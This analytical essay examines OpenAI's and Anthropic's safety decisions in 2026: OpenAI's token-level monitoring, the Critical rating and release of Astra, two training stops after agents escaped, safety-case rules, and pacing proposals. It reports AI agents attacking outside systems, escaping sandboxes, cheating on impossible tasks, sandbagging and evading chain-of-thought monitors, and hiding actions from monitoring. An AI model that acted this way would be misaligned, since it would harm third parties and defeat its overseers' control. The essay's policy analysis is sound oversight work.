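OpenAI's new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

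An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That delay may be short enough for the system to interrupt a long attack, but a short attack could finish first. The system is probably better at limiting damage than at containing a model, so OpenAI still needed to secure the test environments themselves.

The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers, although OpenAI said the figure varies a lot between workloads. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" overstates it. If a company used 40 of every 100 units of computing power for inference that it had to monitor, the monitoring would use another 8 units, raising the company's total computing use by 8%.

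OpenAI did not quantify the cost of the stop itself, saying only that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The largest run was on hold for at most 39 days, counting from the day OpenAI discovered the attack. Even so, about six weeks after the attack the company released the most capable model it had offered widely. This fits the earlier argument that a company loses little of its lead by stopping briefly to finish known security work.

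### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's first conclusion about Astra, reached on the night of 6 August and announced the next day, was that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed this conclusion to several days of tests and the views of experts. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

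The company introduced stricter controls for Astra, including isolated test environments, encrypted model weights and limits on network access, and paused only the internal Astra work that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and safety and alignment work was due to resume first.

There is a good case for stopping the work piece by piece. OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out whether it was Critical and to test the new safeguards on it. Work that can't reach the internet or expose the weights is also less dangerous. But this approach lets a company keep improving a model before outsiders have seen the standard that is supposed to make the improvement safe.

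By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

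The finding came 25 days after the first suspicion. OpenAI had added safeguards by then, so in this case the policy of acting under uncertainty worked roughly as intended. A company that had waited for certainty would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It did not rely on its competitor clause. It argued that it had dealt with both ways Astra could do severe cyber damage: misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

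The main evidence on misuse came from tests in which people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁵). Because the model did not refuse every request, OpenAI also relied on filters outside the model, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts and monitoring across conversations.

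OpenAI also restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described a staged release, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems.

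For the second danger, OpenAI built tests inspired by the July attack. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

This is a large improvement, but finding no attempts doesn't mean the true rate is zero. For example, if a company runs 100 independent tests and sees no attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. At that rate, 1,000 agents given similar tasks would make about 30 attempts. The July incident involved thousands of agents, so even rare misbehaviour matters.

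More worryingly, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. This was partly because Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage at the testers' request.

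OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Both points are fair, but the case for release relied on monitoring as a second line of defence if alignment failed, and a misaligned model might try to evade it. The finding also makes future threshold decisions less reliable, because a model that can hide its abilities could make a mistaken "not Critical" result look sound.

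OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own case, but it did not publish its account of the safeguards for a Critical model until 1 September, two days before the release. The 7 August notice had listed several kinds of control but not the standard they had to meet. Greenblatt had complained about similar timing at Anthropic in 2025, when outsiders had eight days.

### The second stop

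On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on an information-search test gained unauthorized internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since improving its security in August, and it happened 23 days after the company restarted its largest run.

OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) quoted Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for the risks of self-improving AI, saying that "all inference" for the company's most capable models remained stopped. This was broader than the pause in July. Evaluations and internal use depend on inference, and so does reinforcement learning, because a model has to attempt tasks before it can learn from the results.

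Stopping inference doesn't necessarily stop pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, so Carroll's statement doesn't establish whether pretraining continued. "Most capable models" presumably meant models in development rather than the Astra that customers were already using.

This time, OpenAI said in advance that it would resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and attack-testing the system further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quoted a looser condition, that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The first version is much better because a company can show that it has fixed a flaw and run more tests, whereas only the company itself can say whether it feels confident.

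During the stop, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents escaped from strengthened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be separate.

These results reflect badly on the August repairs. After the July attack, OpenAI had closed some of the connections through which a model might reach the internet but kept others for services such as logging and identity checks. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's, the agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI may have judged correctly on 28 August that its new security requirements were in place, but those requirements were not enough to contain its models.

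OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The stop had lasted 6 to 11 days, depending on when it began. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that internal use of the most advanced models also resumed. Frontier training is now offline, and OpenAI intends to keep it offline until it believes its safeguards can prevent unauthorised actions on the internet.

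The offline rule is probably the most useful result of either stop, because it doesn't depend on a model's good behaviour or on staff reacting within half an hour. Its drawback is that a model can't practise using the live internet during training. That gives OpenAI a reason to relax the rule later, and OpenAI will again decide for itself when the safeguards are good enough.

### Outside judgements

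OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, and until then the public could not ask whether the company had met its own condition. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that they had not verified the fixes.

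Kahn concluded from the second escape that the August improvements were insufficient, and OpenAI's testing supports this. Kahn also doubted that the September disclosure was complete. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If so, the stop dealt with only part of the problem. However, Transluce's evidence was inconclusive, and OpenAI had not responded.

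Condon reported that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves called for a slowdown. But President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China. OpenAI therefore could not expect the government to make its rivals stop too, but it stopped training anyway and said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

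The stops show that a leading developer can interrupt expensive work without an agreement among its competitors. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI's framework binds it, because after its agents had hacked another company, OpenAI had legal, political and commercial reasons to stop even without a framework. For example, a reader might start with 50% confidence that the framework is binding, and think a stop after such an attack was 90% likely if it is and 70% likely if it isn't. The stop would then raise the reader's confidence only to 56%.

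The restrictions on Astra count for more. No accident had exposed Astra's abilities, and OpenAI could have withheld its test results for longer, but it published them within a day and accepted a delay to parts of the model's development and release. The recent attack may have made the company more cautious than usual, and a delay of a few weeks is not a great sacrifice, but here it was at least responding to a threshold in its framework.

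### Which steps the framework required

OpenAI took some steps that its framework required and some that it did not, but in one important case it did less than a strict reading required.

| Decision | What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July stop | A review if there was reasonable evidence that safeguards were not working | Went further and paused some training |
| Extra safeguards for Astra | Required once OpenAI forecast that a model would become Critical | Began adding them by 7 August |
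| Halt to Astra's development | Required for a Critical model until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards | Paused only the work that did not meet its new controls |
| Update of the framework | Expected before any model became Critical | Had not finished it when Astra reached the level |
| Release of Astra | Safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk | Judged that Astra had them |
| September stop | Sufficient safeguards during the development of any Critical model | Stopped inference for its most capable models |
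| Offline training | None; limiting internet access was one sample safeguard | Made it a rule for frontier training |

The halt is the hardest entry to judge. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra on 7 August, when it had reason to think the model was Critical but had not finished specifying Critical safeguards. On a looser reading, the new controls counted as the specification, so any work that met them could go ahead. OpenAI could also argue that the halt did not apply until it confirmed the rating on 1 September, by which time it had described the safeguards it needed.

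The looser reading fits the words, since OpenAI only had to specify a standard, not publish it. But it makes the commitment to "halt further development" very weak, because management could write a list of controls on the day a model crosses the threshold and continue wherever those controls are in place. The strict reading seems closer to what a member of the public would have expected.

The September stop was arguably required if the models involved were at the Critical level. OpenAI had just learned that it could not keep its agents off the internet, so it could hardly claim that its safeguards during development were sufficient. A stopping rule based on whether safeguards work is better than the one in the table of thresholds, which depends on whether someone has written them down.

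A breach of the halt rule might not have legal consequences either, even though SB 53 makes developers follow their published frameworks. OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how it complies with California and European Union law. It applies only the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, some of which OpenAI said went beyond legal requirements. If the Governance Framework doesn't apply the halt rule, OpenAI could argue that California can't enforce the rule.

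### A safety case before training

On 28 September, while its training was still stopped, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation, and ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already urged AI companies to write safety cases and share what they learned, and governments to consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy, but OpenAI used them at an earlier stage, during training.

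That makes the safety case harder to write. An aircraft manufacturer can argue about a finished design, but reinforcement learning changes the model during the run, so the case has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI acknowledged that new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability, which is why it calls full safety cases an aspiration. The developer can make a stronger argument about the environment, which it controls, than about the model's future goals or abilities.

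卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed procedure:

1. The training team explains how it will keep the model aligned, contain it and monitor it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research. Any one of them can veto the run.
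4. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan for pausing every affected run.

For example, a safety case for the run that OpenAI restarted in August might have rested on the claim that no agent could reach the internet. Its evidence would have included the new network controls and the results of attack tests. In a good dissenting report, the dissenter would have asked why some services still had outside connections and whether anyone had tried hard to get through them. OpenAI later tested those services and found flaws in nearly all of them, so these questions could have prevented the September escape if the dissenter had the time and computing power to test the answers.

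The individual veto is a real change from the 2025 framework, under which the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal weakness in a safety case, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. But the reviewers' judgements would not be independent, because they work for the same company, read the same documents and want the same model to succeed. The proposal partly addresses this by giving internal oversight bodies access to the safety cases and auditors enough access to check them.

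The automatic pause also improves on the August arrangement, which relied on staff to stop suspicious work. Under the new rule, the run stops if nobody responds.

The requirement's biggest advantage is that it applies to every frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model's rating. Under the Preparedness Framework, the strictest safeguards depend on a test result, and OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped in July. A safety case would put the burden of proof on the company before it knew how capable the new model was. Anthropic's policy was similar between 2024 and early 2026, when the company had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold.

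The weak point is again who judges whether a model is "acceptably safe". That standard needs a limit, but the September proposal calls for arguments about risk without setting a maximum. A team could write an honest, well-structured case that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and the leaders could approve it. OpenAI also described the procedure as guidelines that it was putting into practice internally and expected to change. Unless it turns them into a commitment, a safety case that runs late could be as easy to waive as any other safeguard.

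### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. In late September it was still working on a framework to formalise the safety-case guidelines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, summarises the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release, but it is not a new version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by early December, three months after it released a Critical model.

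The November overview shows that OpenAI's practices had kept developing. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the overview, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This makes an ordered stop much faster, but it doesn't help if nobody notices the problem.

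OpenAI's rewrite of its rules while Astra was crossing the threshold was, in substance, mostly a late correction. The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI had a valuable model whose future depended on the result, but the old rule for Critical models was a placeholder that the company had said from the start it would replace. OpenAI also added protections instead of removing them. Isolation, monitoring and offline training are all stricter than anything the 2025 framework specifically required.

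It was a relaxation in one respect. The published rule required OpenAI to halt until it had defined the safeguards. In practice, the company defined them as it went and continued wherever it thought they were adequate. This may have been safer than it sounds, since the continued work included the tests and safety research that the safeguards depended on. But OpenAI could have written an exception for that work in 2025, when it would have had no particular model to protect.

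The new version will settle much of the argument. If it requires OpenAI to stop whenever its safeguards fail during training, it will turn the company's improvised decision in September into a stronger rule than the one it replaces. OpenAI will have removed its one explicit instruction to halt, after finding it inconvenient, if the new version only requires the company to document its safeguards and keep going.

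## September to December 2026: Anthropic's delay and the proposals for a shared pace

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. No accident forced the delay, and the company's safety framework almost certainly did not require it. On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits that all the leading developers would share. Both companies had come to support slowing AI progress in some way, but neither intended to stop, and the Trump administration did not want to make them stop.

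### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

Anthropic had already stopped some training that summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

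Less than two weeks after that news, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed "pacing", in which companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework.

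Amodei thought the slowdown that campaigners called for in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models now misbehave in ways that researchers can examine and try to correct, and he believed that one or two extra years of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

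This argument is good for alignment research but much weaker for other work that is behind schedule. Security engineers did not need a deceptive model to start protecting model weights against foreign states, a project that would take five years by one estimate. Legislatures could also have used the time. Amodei's view is at least compatible with Anthropic's September 2023 promise to pause, which applied only once a model had become dangerous.

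The term "pacing" is also vague. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause because he thinks AI progress might resume in worse conditions after a pause, but he complains that nobody knows how pacing would work in practice. Unless someone specifies a speed and a way to enforce it, a company can say it is pacing while changing very little.

### Amodei's three steps

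In the first step, every leading developer would bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

The next proposal was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law had been the main obstacle to the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023.

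Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China, while recognising that compliance would be hard to verify. Amodei wanted the United States to keep its export controls in the meantime.

Amodei's figures suggest that the last step matters more than its position implies. He wanted an extra year or two for alignment research, but in November he wrote that US companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If both figures are right, the United States can't gain all of that time and keep its lead by slowing down alone. It would also have to slow China's progress, through an agreement or export controls.

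### Can embedded evaluators check anything?

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had brought in METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture by the end of November. Earlier that month, METR had also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and thought that much of the acceleration came from the help of AI itself.

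Outsiders could not have measured that from published models. An embedded evaluator might also have noticed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were not running on contractors' conversations.

The most detailed objection came from Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that banks accept those supervisors only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He thought a closer comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed as an independent check on its client Enron.

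Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expected many evaluators to apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth of that for similar work at neighbouring desks. If they earned the same, the money would presumably come from people with a stake in the company. He quoted another critic, SE Gyges, who argued that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had over it.

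Karpf is right that embedded evaluators can't make a company do anything, but they can be useful witnesses if they are free to publish what they find, and METR had criticised Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy. The test will be whether Anthropic keeps evaluators who say that a model should be delayed. A law could let a public body choose and pay the evaluators, which would answer most of Karpf's objection.

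### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary, though it mentions possible future laws.

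The accord gave Amodei's first step some industry support, but it did not include a request to slow down. Trump promised that day not to "stifle" AI, and had already refused to slow its development while the United States was ahead of China. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

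That same day, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was presenting new products, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the problem was that executives dismissed their staff's warnings, not that OpenAI lacked internal checks. An agreement to add more checks doesn't help much if managers can ignore the results.

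The government did take one step towards global coordination by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline can help the two countries deal with an accident, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap of 19 October includes a goal on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027. Like the other Roadmap goals, it is nonbinding.

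### What Anthropic held back

Amodei announced the November delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), along with several other restrictions, and news reports often confused them. Johnson, for example, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and limiting employees' use of it, and that the delay gave researchers six more weeks. The six weeks applied to a different model, which Anthropic had not begun to train.

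Anthropic decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it then had, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the protection of its model weights. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's paragraph on the delay in full.

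Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, were not good enough for more capable models. The pause delayed some launches. Models already on sale stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Separately, Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The limit addressed the risks from internal use, which delaying a release does not reduce.

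| Restriction | What Anthropic held back | When it ends | Did the RSP require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of training for the next generation | January 2027 at the earliest | Almost certainly not |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When the misuse classifiers are good enough | Not clearly |
| Limit on internal use | Full use of one frontier model by employees | After more testing and better monitoring | Apparently not |
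| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days after training | No |

Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Most of the first group came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that make models more capable. These moves may matter more than the six-week delay, because the researchers will work on safety instead of capabilities for as long as they stay in their new teams, which could be after the delay ends.

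### Did the RSP require the delay?

The RSP's promises to delay apply only to models that have passed the threshold for automated AI research. That threshold measures progress against what it would be without AI's help and against the pace before AI contributed much. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier is similar but not equivalent, because it compares one year with the next and covers only well-specified tasks.

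Even if a model had crossed the threshold, neither of the policy's two conditions about competitors seems to have been met. According to Amodei, US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic had no clear lead. OpenAI's agents had escaped twice since July, so Anthropic could hardly have had strong evidence that its rivals' risks were contained.

The release pause comes closest to being required by the policy, because Anthropic has promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections. But Amodei described a standard for more capable models and did not describe a failure to meet the existing one.

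Anthropic was more cautious than its policy required, as it had been with Mythos Preview in April. It could have started the run in November without breaking any promise.

### How much time does a waiting period buy?

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable, but safety research can go ahead. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a small first step towards the law he wants. That law would start with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people intervening or understanding what it does.

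A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would have taken just over nine days with the new one, so the wait sets them back by less than five days. If the new model would triple the speed, the setback would be about nine days. The rule therefore sets a developer back most when a model is a large advance, which is also when people most need time to study it.

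Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, assessed the proposals with a more elaborate model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays to two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
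|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The 60 to 90-day estimate generously assumes that developers apply the wait to every small improvement in a model, and Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain. The forecasting model's median estimate was that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thought was slightly too low. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

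Olle Häggström sharply criticized the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. He now thought he should have said 85. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because work with the older models would continue.

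The wait clearly does little to slow development. It is more useful as a trial of how a legal rule might work, because Anthropic will have to decide which models "advance the frontier" and which research counts as improving capabilities. A company could release many small updates and say that none of them qualifies, or call an efficiency project routine engineering. Legislators would need to settle those questions before they could write a 90-day rule that works.

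### The thresholds that OpenAI proposed

Later on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on these limits.

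Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The word "evolving" makes that reading plausible, since a limit that moves whenever a model approaches it restricts little. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards is more substantial, but its value depends on who judges the demonstration.

According to Downes, OpenAI pointed to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. It would give companies a common scale, which they now lack. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out a cyberattack without making it better at predicting text, so regulators would still need to test directly for dangerous abilities.

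Amodei's plan for legislation has a similar structure. He said the government could slow AI down by limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He was open to both but preferred the second, because it rewards companies for building safer technology. A federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause was necessary.

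Lifland would rather limit computing power for now. He supports letting a government block dangerous training and releases, but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Officials can count chips much more easily than they can decide whether a model is safe enough. However, a cap on computing power treats careful and careless companies alike.

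Amodei's preferred rule is close to the one Anthropic adopted for itself in 2023 and withdrew in February 2026, except that a government would impose it on everyone. Evan Hubinger had described such a government-imposed rule as the second stage of the original plan. Amodei's support for it therefore fits Anthropic's explanation that it objected only to pausing unilaterally.

### Which problem each proposal would solve

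A developer may continue because it doesn't trust its rivals to wait, or because it would gain by continuing even if they waited. These two reasons need different remedies. In the invented example below, two companies each decide whether to wait three months for late safeguards, and each number rates how good a result is for the company making the decision.

| | Rival waits | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
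| Company waits | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 2.5 | 2 |

Each company does best if both wait and worst if it waits alone. If the chance that the rival waits is *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* on average and continuing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so waiting is better only when *p* is above 80%. A company that is 60% sure its rival will wait will therefore continue, though it would rather that both waited. Embedded evaluators who could confirm that the rival's training had stopped might raise its confidence to 90%, and then it would wait.

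If overtaking a rival that has stopped is worth 4 instead of 2.5, continuing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so trust between the companies would not change the decision. A legal penalty of 1.5 for any company that continues would make waiting the better choice again once *p* is above 50%. Amodei's proposed law could impose such a penalty, but the accord, the evaluators and OpenAI's thresholds could not, because they are voluntary.

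| Proposal | Problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Rivals and the public can't see whether a company keeps its word | Evaluators can't stop the company |
| Shared thresholds, from Altman and Brockman | Each company draws its own lines and can move them | Nobody penalises a company that crosses one |
| White House accord | Companies have no common minimum of controls and audits | It neither slows anyone down nor binds them legally |
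| Amodei's proposed law | A careful company loses ground to one that ignores the limits | It can't control developers in China |
| Coordination with China | A slowdown in one country lets the other catch up | Each side needs a way to verify the other's compliance |

A law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, but the accord may not give companies the same protection. They may need that protection most under OpenAI's proposal, because competitors would be agreeing to limit how good their products can become.

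A law had become more likely by the end of November. Johnson wrote that a broad backlash against AI had partly defined the midterm elections, and that the Democratic leader in the House had promised to make AI regulation a top priority for the party's new majority. A bill would still need the signature of a president who didn't want to slow down, or enough votes to override a veto.

### What the critics wanted instead

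Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum, leave states free to go further, and not weaken companies' liability for harm. But he disagreed with Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy, in which it tries to stay near the front of the field so that others copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that this leads others to race towards superintelligence too, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is "woefully inadequate". He pointed out that Amodei thinks the strategy works to some extent even for a company that isn't in first place. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat and still influence its competitors.

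Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. The coalition made its statement before the delay was public, so it wasn't judging the delay. But postponing one training run by six weeks doesn't satisfy people who want Anthropic to stop using AI to build better AI.

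Lifland also wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If a year or two is enough, Amodei's plan might work with strict export controls. If it takes ten years, a slowdown among democracies can't provide enough time, and an agreement with China becomes necessary, however difficult.

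Karpf doubted that Anthropic should help design the rules. He accepted that Amodei was sincere, but argued that the proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise them when they got in its way. He observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. OpenAI said in September that it would postpone its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was then reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

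### How much does the delay prove?

A six-week delay is significant for Anthropic. If its lead over the nearest US competitor is three months, the delay uses up almost half of it. The delay is also slightly longer than OpenAI's hold on its largest training run that summer, which followed an attack on another company. Anthropic acted without such an accident, so its delay is better evidence of what it will do voluntarily.

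One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was partly an illusion, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that a fake pause would be an egregious deception and that an employee would probably expose it. That is somewhat reassuring, but embedded evaluators could settle the question by checking whether the company had planned the November start and how it used its chips instead.

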